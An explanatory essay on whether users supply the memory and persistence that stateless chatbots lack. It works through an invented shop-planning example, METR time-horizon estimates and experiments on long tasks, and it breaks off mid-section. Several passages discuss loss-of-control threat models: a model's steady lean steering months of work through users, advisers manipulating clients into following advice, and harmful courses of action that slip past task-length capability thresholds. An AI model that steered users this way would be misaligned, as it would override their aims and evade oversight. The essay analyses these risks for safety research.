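# Can people supply the memory and persistence that a stateless AI system lacks?

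## What a stateless model lacks and what its users do for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that take text as input and generate text as output. These models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one use to the next except what someone puts back into their input. People still rely on them in projects that last for weeks or months. Users keep notes, carry out the steps the model proposes, and return with the results to ask for the next step. This arrangement particularly interests AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They often judge a model partly by the length of task it can finish on its own, but a model with a patient user may bring about things it could not bring about alone.

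### One call and one session

A call is a single use of a model, from input to finished output. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the picking involves chance, the same input can lead to different replies. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a probabilistic input-output system.

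A call leaves no trace in the model because generating a reply does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine its output. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, explain that a query and its response stand alone unless someone explicitly includes more context. They see this as an advantage as well as a defect, since one model can answer many unrelated queries without carrying anything over from one to another.

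A chat still reads as one continuous conversation because the chat program keeps the transcript and sends it to the model again at every turn. When a user types a twentieth message, the model processes the first nineteen messages, their replies and the new message as one long text. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, the program has to drop or shorten the older parts. Perrier and Bennett warn that earlier decisions can disappear or reverse if the history sent back to the model is incomplete or altered, and that any one part of the input can lose influence as more text is added around it.

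A session is one continuous conversation or run. After it ends, the model cannot access its contents unless a person or program sends the transcript again. Many products now store notes between sessions, but those notes are kept in software outside the model and reach it only as input text.

### Five functions and a bicycle shop

Ines, an invented user, wants to open a small bicycle-repair shop within six months and plans it with a chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions. Someone has to store the state of the work, start each next step, act in the world, notice and fix errors, and keep the goal steady. Sumers and colleagues sort the parts of a language agent (a model that software connects to an environment) into memory, actions and a decision-making loop, which roughly correspond to storing, acting and starting. When a person does these jobs, fixing errors and keeping the goal steady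 need separate treatment, because a person can store information and carry out actions without checking anything.

Storing the state means keeping a record of what has happened, what remains to be done and what Ines has decided. In January the model generates a sensible list of tasks: budget, premises, permits, suppliers, opening. A new session the next morning contains none of it. Ines copies the list into a document, adds dates and the highest rent she can pay, and pastes the document into the chat whenever she starts a new session. Engineers would call this document a handoff note, a text written at the end of one session so that the next can continue. If she leaves out the rent limit, the next plan will not account for it. Perrier and Bennett trace the apparent persistence of such a system to the way the user curates, summarises and adds back earlier output.

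A model computes only when something calls it, so between Ines's visits nothing is running that could detect an approaching deadline. When she falls ill for ten days in February, the project stops for those ten days while a landlord's reply waits in her inbox. Starting the model again is called re-invocation, and a timer or another program can do it as well as a returning user. Here, Ines does it by opening the chat on Monday mornings and asking what comes next.

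She also acts for the model. Software can turn a model's text into actions such as sending a message or running a program, but her chatbot isn't connected to any. She visits the premises, signs the lease and pays the deposit. The model's input includes a description of the workshop only because she saw it and typed one.

Even a small error rate can make a long task likely to fail. If each step goes right 99 times in 100 and a single mistake spoils the whole, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness in the AI agents of that period, which seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. A person who checks each result can stop a mistake from spreading to the next step. In March the model's list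 of permits omits the one for storing used oil. Further questions in the same session might not reveal the omission, since nothing in the input contradicts the list. The model corrects the list only after a city official rejects the application and Ines pastes the rejection letter into the chat.

Holding the goal steady is the least visible of the five. By May, Ines's document has grown long, so she shortens it and happens to cut the sentence where she said she wants to repair bicycles, not sell them. The next plan includes a shelf of new electric bicycles and a loan to pay for them. This plan is reasonable for the shop that the notes now describe. Ines may notice the change and restore the sentence, or she may find the plan convincing and sign for the loan.

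The table shows who fills each function at each step and who plans the step, meaning who decides what to do and in what order.

| Step | Who plans | Who stores the state | Who starts | Who acts | Who catches errors | Who holds the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: task list and budget | Model | Ines | Ines | Ines | No error yet | Ines |
| February: lease | Model | Ines | Ines, ten days late | Ines | Ines, who corrects a floor area in a draft letter | Ines |
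| March: permits | Model | Ines | Ines | Ines | A city official; Ines and the model make the repair | Ines |
| April: tools and suppliers | Model and Ines | Ines | Ines | Ines | A supplier, who queries an order | Ines |
| May: stock and financing | Model | Ines, with a gap | Ines | Ines | Ines or nobody | Ines, if she restores the sentence |
| June: opening week | Ines | Ines | Ines | Ines | Ines | Whoever settled the matter in May |

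Ines does nearly everything that takes time, and most of the steps she follows come from the model's replies. The example is deliberately lopsided, and many users plan more than she does. Experiments would be needed to find out how much of the planning a person could take over.

### How long a model can work without Ines

METR's time horizon does not account for the help a person might give the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model may finish much sooner.

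METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The model then attempts every task, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

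where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives one half. For a success rate of 80%, t comes out as h × 0.25^(1/b), so with b = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

During the test, the model gets help from software but not from a person. METR runs it inside a scaffold, a program that stores the record of the work, feeds it back into the model, calls the model again after each action and executes its commands. The task instructions state the goal, and the model has to keep pursuing it and catch its own mistakes.

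METR's estimates have risen quickly, from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026. The later figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR cautioned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours. At 80% success, Mythos Preview reaches about 4 hours on METR's chart, according to Naam's critical essay of November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, but that estimate was extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured.

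Estimates of long time horizons rest on few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or longer. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

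METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful. Running a small business takes a lot of this kind of judgment, which is a reason not to apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to Ines's shop.

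In records of real work, agents are also less reliable than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the horizon falls to about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who works on such problems every day may be up to ten times faster. That difference does not explain the whole gap, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested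 six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The premise that a model can manage only short tasks is therefore weaker than it was. In 2025 a user could work for a week with a model whose horizon was under two hours, and the user clearly made the difference. In 2026 the best models finish, without a person, some tasks that would take a skilled human a day or two. A six-month project at forty hours a week is about 1,000 hours of work, which is about 65 times, or six doublings above, the 16 hours that METR could still measure. Newsroom America gives a pace of one doubling every four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, six doublings would take two years if the trend continued and applied to work like Ines's, but nobody has shown either.

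### Longer tasks and a different direction

People who discuss cases like this one often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that a person and a model together finish longer tasks than the model finishes alone. The second is that, over the long run, the project follows the model's tendencies rather than the person's aims. A tendency here is a regular pattern in what the model produces, such as business plans that lean towards borrowing and expansion, and it needs no intention behind it.

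The claims about reach and direction need different tests. To test reach, a researcher gives the same long tasks to the model alone, to a person working with the model, and to people without a model, since the person in the pair may have done all the work. To test direction, the researcher keeps the person and her aims the same and swaps the model. If Ines ends up selling electric bicycles with one chatbot and repairing old ones with another, the model has partly determined the direction. If the result changes only when her stated aims change, she has determined it.

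Either claim can be true without the other. Ines might open exactly the shop she first described, two months early, which would be reach without any change of direction. Or she might take the loan, drift into retail and close by the autumn. The project would then have followed the model's plans without finishing anything the model could not have finished alone.

Both claims bear on loss of control, in which AI systems shape events against human intentions and people cannot readily correct it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the organisation aims to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and task length is an obvious candidate. If the reach claim is true, a model can set more in motion than its short horizon suggests, because the test leaves out the people who would carry the work on. Reach alone is compatible with full human control, since a longer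 project that Ines chose and can stop is still hers. A short horizon stops being reassuring only if the direction claim is also true, because a model that cannot finish a week's work alone could then still set the course of work that lasts for months.

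## Arguments that an adviser and its followers form one long-range planner

Writers on AI risk were already debating in 2012 whether an adviser without memory could set the course of months of work. Such advisers existed only in thought experiments then, but chatbots have since made the idea practical. The argument that an adviser could do this has three premises and a conclusion.

1. From any description of the state of a project, the model proposes a next step.
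2. The model's tendencies are stable, so the steps it proposes in separate sessions are compatible with one another.
3. People carry out the steps and return with a description of the result.
4. A course of action therefore persists for weeks or months, although no session remembers it.

The conclusion is only about persistence. Showing that the course also follows the model's tendencies rather than Ines's aims would require the further premise that those tendencies determine what the steps contain more than her aims do.

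Today's chatbots easily satisfy the first premise. Their developers train them to answer, so they produce a next step for almost any half-finished project. But notes that leave out the reason for a decision can mislead them. If Ines's notes record that she turned down a workshop but not that she did so because its cellar was damp, the chatbot may well recommend the same workshop when the landlord lowers the rent.

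The premise that people return to the adviser is less likely to hold over longer periods. If Ines comes back each week with a probability of 95%, the chance that she is still coming back after 26 weeks is 0.95^26, or about 26%. Long courses of action therefore depend on unusually persistent users. Such users often persist because they have strong aims of their own, which may make them the hardest to steer.

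### Whether a tendency can stand in for a stored plan

The premise about stable tendencies is the hardest to support, because a plan usually persists only if somebody remembers it. But memory isn't always necessary. A strong chess player can take over a stranger's game halfway through, because the position on the board contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. A more general result holds for Markov decision processes, which are problems with a set of states, a set of actions in each state, and fixed probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. If the states and actions are finite in number, the current state is fully visible, and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones, then some rule that looks only at the current state does as well over a long course of action as any rule that also uses the past.

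This result depends on two conditions that matter for Ines. First, the rule must suit the long run, which requires someone to have worked out beforehand which states lead to good ones later. A language model could get such a rule only from its training or from reasoning during the session. Second, the state must be fully visible, but a chatbot receives only what Ines types.

Even when the description of a project is complete, separate sessions can give different advice if two options are equally good. Suppose two workshops would suit Ines equally well and the model recommends each of them half the time. If her notes don't record the choice, the recommendations in five separate sessions all agree with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. With a stored plan, the model would choose only once. The problem disappears after Ines signs a lease, since every later description of the project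 includes the address. Other decisions, such as keeping prices low for the first year, aren't automatically included in later descriptions, so a new session can easily undo them.

Perrier and Bennett doubt that the tendencies are stable. They note that attempts to make replies less random have had mixed results, and that a small change in wording can lead to a very different output. They require that an observer be able to recognise a persisting agent as the same agent across separate runs, and they find little basis for that in a model that starts each time without added context.

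The argument can still hold if the advice is stable only on average. Suppose the advice in each session shifts the project by a constant lean b plus a random amount of typical size σ. After n sessions the lean adds up to n × b, while the random shifts, if independent, partly cancel and typically add up to only √n × σ. The lean overtakes the randomness once n exceeds (σ/b)². If the lean is a fifth as large as the randomness, this takes 25 sessions, or about six months of Mondays. A tendency towards borrowing that nobody would notice in a single answer could then determine how the shop is financed.

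This calculation assumes that the shifts add up and that Ines never corrects them. If she instead pulls the project back by a fraction c of its distance from her aim in every session, the drift levels off at b/c. If c is a quarter, the drift never exceeds four sessions' worth of lean, compared with 26 over the half-year without correction. A stable tendency can therefore replace a stored plan only where the description is complete enough, earlier choices have left traces, and the user corrects little.

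### Tool AI and oracles

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed AI systems whose users would decide whether to act on the advice, as a human adviser's clients do. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI, for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow, change or ignore. In his account, both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user. He argued that programmers could simply leave out the execution, since nearly all software keeps it separate from the calculation. If a tool needed more data, he added, it could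 display a suggestion to collect some.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader gave an early version of the argument about advisers and followers. The reader agreed that a program built only to output directions will do nothing else, and that this is probably fine for driving. But the reader argued that people who followed big, complicated plans they didn't understand might unknowingly help the system take over the world. The reader thought a system would need more intelligence to do this through people than by acting directly. Another reader, a system administrator, doubted that people would keep carrying out a system's advice themselves. When one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

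Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in the same comments that powerful systems built as tools would fail in much the same way as those built as agents, because the underlying mathematics is similar, though he did not deny that there was some difference in safety. In a longer reply, he focused on the step where the tool reports to its user. To explain a plan well, a system needs a model of the user and a standard for good explanations, and either can go wrong. He borrowed the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain, the patient despairs and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a plan needs a human's approval, and this is still the main gap in the argument.

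In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a related proposal, an Oracle AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky had insisted that his tool was different because people usually imagined an oracle as a goal-directed agent that its makers had locked in a box.

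The oracle debate also raised the problem of repeated questions. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the danger that an oracle's answers manipulate people into asking easier questions. Readers of Karnofsky's post had already argued about this in 2012. One held that a system concerned only with the current question has no reason to influence later ones. Another replied that separate copies might coordinate without communicating, each acting on what it expects the others to do. The numbered argument doesn't require such coordination, because copies of the same model share the same tendencies.

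Developments since then have been mixed for both sides. Early chatbots were very close to the kind of tool Karnofsky wanted. But the separation he relied on also lets programmers add the execution step as easily as they can leave it out. Branwen had argued that they would add it, since systems that act are more useful to their owners and better at learning. Karnofsky (2016) later described his scepticism about the institute and its supporters in the past tense, and he went on to fund work on AI risk as head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky restated his position with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they accept that AI has no wants of its own but maintain that people can reason about it as though it did. The numbered argument likewise treats the model and user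 together as if they were a planner.

### Bounded services and predictions that come true

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent with goals in the world. He conceded that an adviser affects the world through its clients, so that the line between oracle and agent can blur. He then asked what developers should optimise advice for. Let p be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, V the expected value of the result if she does, and V₀ the value if she ignores it. A system optimised for results maximises

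p × V + (1 − p) × V₀

and whenever V is greater than V₀, it scores higher by raising p, which means by talking the client into it. A system optimised for results on condition that the client accepts the advice maximises V alone. Since p has dropped out of the calculation, manipulating the client gains nothing.

Drexler's solution removes the incentive to push, but V can still bias the advice. If the system values growth too highly, it will recommend the loan to Ines without pressuring her, and do so again the following week. If V includes what happens in later sessions, advice that makes Ines more dependent or compliant can raise V, even though p for the current step plays no role. The protection is complete only if V covers a single step, which is the aim of myopic training. Drexler expected competition to work against his solution, since the most popular adviser may give the most appealing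 advice rather than the most useful.

He also doubted that people would hand over strategic decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead, and people usually have time to choose among them. He argued that a long-term strategy doesn't have to be a long-term commitment either, because people normally revise strategies as circumstances and preferences change. Ines could therefore ask for three ways to finance the shop and choose one. The decision remains hers as long as the options differ in the respects she cares about. If all three include a loan, the model's tendency has determined that she will borrow whichever one she chooses.

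Drexler has kept to his view that AI systems need not resemble minds. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds shaped by evolution and mislead them about AI. Strange Cities' sympathetic *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking. His view does little to weaken the numbered argument, because the advice of a system without wants can still lean one way.

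Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) moved the discussion from advice to prediction. Its characters argue about whether a system trained only to predict accurately would start to produce self-fulfilling prophecies, which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as prophecies that make themselves more likely. Some readers replied that ordinary training gives a predictor no reason to do so. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how it could happen anyway if the operators keep asking the same question and the system takes into account that it made the previous prediction. Its answers change until it reaches one that remains true after it is announced.

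Ines could produce the same effect with a chatbot that remembers nothing. Suppose she asks how many customers to expect each week and stocks the shop accordingly, and that the number who then come is 20 plus half the forecast. After a forecast of 10, 25 customers come. She pastes this number into the next session, receives a forecast of 25 and gets 32 or 33 customers. The figures approach 40, where the forecast and the result agree. Any other first forecast would also lead to 40, so the outcome here depends on the customers. With other relations between forecast and result, the two can agree at several different numbers, and the first forecast can determine which one the shop reaches. *FixDT* (2023), a later post by Demski, discusses how to choose among several beliefs that would each make themselves true.

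### Whose plan it is

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks up a museum's location before going there. They hold that the entry is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, just as a healthy person's memory of the address is. In their account, the entry counts as a belief because Otto always has the notebook with him, rarely acts without it, can easily get at the information and trusts it automatically. A further condition is that he once consciously accepted the information, but they leave open how much this matters. They also allow that another person could play the notebook's role, for instance in an unusually interdependent couple.

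If the chatbot is Otto, then Ines is the notebook, and a poor one. Otto opens his notebook when he needs it, but the model can only ask a question and wait for Ines to type something, and in February she is unavailable for ten days. Even when she is there, access is unreliable because she chooses what to include, rewrites it and sometimes cuts a sentence. The model comes much closer to meeting the condition of trust, since it generally treats her notes as correct, which is how her cut in May led to a plan full of electric bicycles. The condition of earlier acceptance is harder to apply, because no session accepted her rent limit before she wrote it down.

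If Ines takes Otto's place, her document meets most of the conditions, because she carries it with her, reads it easily, trusts it and has accepted its contents. The chatbot is also available at any hour, and she may trust it too readily. But it generates new text instead of returning what she once accepted, so it is more like an adviser than a memory. If the pair forms one extended mind, Ines is at its centre.

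Clark and Chalmers's conditions are about beliefs, so Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is more useful for plans. Bratman treats a plan as a lasting commitment. Someone with a plan doesn't reconsider it without a reason, works out how to carry it out, and rejects options that don't fit it. Unlike a desire, which may influence what a person does, an intention settles it. People need such commitments because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

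By this standard, the model's tendency is closer to a desire than to a plan. A tendency to recommend loans can return in every session without determining which loan to take or ruling out steps that conflict with last month's decision. When the model does reject such a step, it does so because the notes record the decision. The commitment is also easy to remove. When Ines cuts the sentence about repairing bicycles, the model doesn't object in later sessions, whereas a business partner committed to a repair shop would probably ask what had happened to it. On Bratman's account, the plan belongs to Ines from the moment she adopts it, even if the model wrote every line. She can still be committed to a plan that serves her badly, so owning it doesn't guarantee that she controls where it leads.

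### The user's own aims

The most obvious objection to the direction claim is that Ines has her own aims and can refuse. If she rejects a loan of 40,000 euros and asks for something safer, the model may propose one of 15,000. Her refusal removes some options, but the model's tendencies still affect the choice among the rest. Refusal protects her best when she has a clear preference and understands what is at stake. In January she has no opinion about selling accessories or opening on Sundays, and the model's proposals help form one.

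Advice may change Ines's aims during the project, which complicates the test of swapping the model while her aims stay the same. If she ends up wanting a shop full of electric bicycles, she might have learned something about her business, or repeated similar suggestions might have gradually led her away from her original idea. One reasonable check is to show her how her plans changed and which changes began with the model, then ask whether she would make them again.

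Users also filter and alter the steps, as Ines does when she corrects a floor area in a letter. An alteration counts as correction in the b/c formula if it moves the step towards the user's aim, but one that only makes the step easier to carry out does not change the lean. A user can therefore edit nearly every reply and still drift, if all her edits concern addresses, dates and floor areas.

A sceptic can go further and say that the person then has the long horizon, not the model, since she remembers, returns and stays committed. This is correct for storage and persistence, and it counts against calling the model itself a long-range planner. The remaining dispute is about direction, and Drexler's account of human roles in AI research helps to clarify it. He distinguishes participating in the process, guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring it for problems and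 intervening. Ines participates in everything, but she guides the project only while she compares its results with what she wanted. In May she may carry out a plan for several weeks without making that comparison. During those weeks she supplies the persistence, but much of the direction comes from the model's proposals.

Helping with a long task is different from steering it. Ordinary help explains most of what an observer would see, including frequent use, long duration and steps that come mainly from the model, so the burden of proof is on those who claim that the model determined the direction. Whether one model nudges many users the same way is a separate question, because each user might drift only slightly.

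### Task length as a threshold

AI developers and regulators use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold based on task length can miss a harmful course of action that people carry on for the model. For example, 26 weekly sessions divide Ines's 1,000-hour project into stretches of about 38 hours, and in each stretch the model only has to propose what she should do next.

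The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged early that year that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Users can partly substitute for autonomous operation, but if a system can't choose steps that serve a long-term goal, they have to supply that judgment themselves.

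Task length is therefore still informative for some kinds of harm. If a course of action includes an openly criminal step, an honest user will refuse to take it, so the model would have to carry out that step alone or deceive the user. A malicious user may go ahead, but then the user is directing the action, and the problem is misuse rather than loss of control. The threshold is least informative when every step looks reasonable to the person who carries it out, as the loan and the electric bicycles do to Ines.

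Evaluators could test part of this argument without following anyone for six months. They could give separate sessions of the same model notes from the middle of many projects, leaving the stated goal out of some copies, and record whether the proposed steps fit together and what outcome they tend toward. Giving the same notes to a second model would show whether that tendency comes from the first model or from the notes.

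## Model experiments: which parts of planning a person can take over

In a real project like Ines's, planning and execution are mixed together, so it is hard to tell how much of the planning a person could take over. Researchers can separate the two in experiments by giving a model a finished plan, changing its record of earlier steps, or starting it afresh for every step, and then measuring how far it gets.

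### How errors limit the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a short formula. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly. Suppose that p stays the same throughout the task, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that nobody repairs mistakes. The chance of getting through t steps without a mistake is then p^t. To find the task length at which this chance has dropped to a success rate s, one solves p^t = s for t:

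H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. At 99.5% the horizon is 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how METR's time horizons could grow exponentially while scores on short tests improved less and less.

Their formula leaves out the person, so the separate calculation below adds Ines. Its rates are invented, and it is useful only for comparing the kinds of help she can give. Let r be the share of the model's errors that she notices and repairs before they spread. The probability that a step fails permanently is then (1 − p) × (1 − r). If p is 0.99 and she repairs 90% of errors, one step in a thousand fails permanently, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693.

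Her work is spread over many sessions, though, each ending with a handoff note. Let m be the number of steps in a session and h the probability that the handoff fails because the note omits or distorts something essential. With m = 20 and h = 2%, the horizon falls by half, to about 345 steps. Even if she caught every error within the sessions, the handoffs would limit the horizon to about 686 steps.

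Finally, let q be the probability that the plan is sound, meaning that the project succeeds if every step goes as planned. The chance of getting through n sessions is

P = q × [(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^m × (1 − h)]^n

With a sound plan and the rates above, 26 weekly sessions succeed about 35% of the time. If the plan is sound only 40% of the time, P can never reach 50%, however carefully Ines checks the individual steps, because a correct budget doesn't help if nobody needs the shop. Noticing early that the plan is failing and replacing it would help. If a second plan also had a 40% chance of being sound, independently of the first, and she always recognised a failing plan in time to start again, her chance of ending up with a sound plan would be 64%. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the same model may well make the same mistake twice, and a shop in the wrong street can take a year to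 fail.

The calculation is too strict in treating every unrepaired error as fatal, since many errors in real projects only cause delays or added expense. It may also be too generous in keeping p constant however long a session lasts.

### Execution when someone else supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The model's input contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the experimenters name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The named words give the model its plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs, so it only has to execute the steps.

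Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, did this task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the chance that the best model, Qwen3-32B, still had an error-free total fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started much higher, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way. Measurements of single turns confirmed this drop.

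Two possible causes are that the input gets longer with every turn and that it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains another mistake. They found the same pattern in more realistic tests of agents, including one in which the agent shops on a simulated website.

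Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models without this ability, deleting the earlier turns from the input reduced the effect of earlier wrong answers, but prompting the models to check their own answers did not remove it.

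This suggests that a fresh session can help by itself, since Ines pastes in the current state of her project and leaves behind the transcript with its false starts. But the state she pastes has to be right. Per-turn accuracy counts an update as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, so a thinking model's updates can still count as correct thirty turns after the total went wrong. Similarly, if Ines mistyped her rent in January, a chatbot can do the arithmetic correctly and still get next year's costs wrong.

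Thinking before answering also let models do longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while even very large models managed at most six when they had to answer directly. Those were the strong models of 2025, and the task is artificial. A model that fails at it will struggle with long real tasks, but success doesn't guarantee that a model can do them, because a real task usually offers many possible actions at each step.

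Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed the history entirely. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution failed with more than five or six disks.

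The system, called MAKER, makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new arrangement. As in chess, the call needs no memory beyond the current position.

To catch errors, MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

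1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each call gives the right move with probability p = 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row with one call per move is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the error rate to about one move in a billion, and the whole puzzle then comes out right about 99.9% of the time. MAKER used a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without written reasoning, and solved the puzzle without an error. The program also discarded every answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one time in a thousand for shorter ones.

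Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when a model had to carry out many steps in one turn, probably because the pieces being voted on were too large. When each answer covers a long chain of steps, several answers rarely agree exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reaching a decision grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. Voting works on small pieces with a definite answer. Ines could ask in three new sessions whether her sums add up and go with the majority, but if she asked each session for a complete business plan, she would get three different plans and no majority.

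MAKER is the clearest demonstration that a stateless model can take part in a very long task. A program stored the state and started each new call, which was clerical work that a very patient person could have done without understanding the puzzle. But the model did not have to break the task down, because Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every prompt and fixed the size of a step beforehand. They did this to study execution separately from what they call insight. When nobody supplies a strategy, models suggest this one most often, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how well they would plan less famous projects. The team has also begun to let models split tasks and vote on the splits, with promising early results on the multiplication of large numbers.

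The method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. When there is no right answer and the model favors one option, voting strengthens that preference. If a model recommends a loan in 60% of sessions, requiring a three-vote lead raises that to 77%, and requiring a five-vote lead raises it to 88%. In the earlier drift calculation, this means voting removes the random shifts between sessions but keeps the constant lean. Voting can therefore make longer tasks possible while making their direction depend more on the model.

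Meyerson and colleagues expect small steps to make AI safer, since each call receives little information, can do little and is easy to audit. That seems right for harm a single call might do, but small steps do not protect against a bad strategy. A million calls that follow their instructions would carry out a bad strategy as well as a good one, and none would receive enough information to show that anything was wrong.

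### What a session should contain of the past

Most users keep to one long conversation and add details as they think of them, as Ines does when she mentions the budget on Monday and the size of the workshop a few messages later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers models' performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of work, such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, and cut each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

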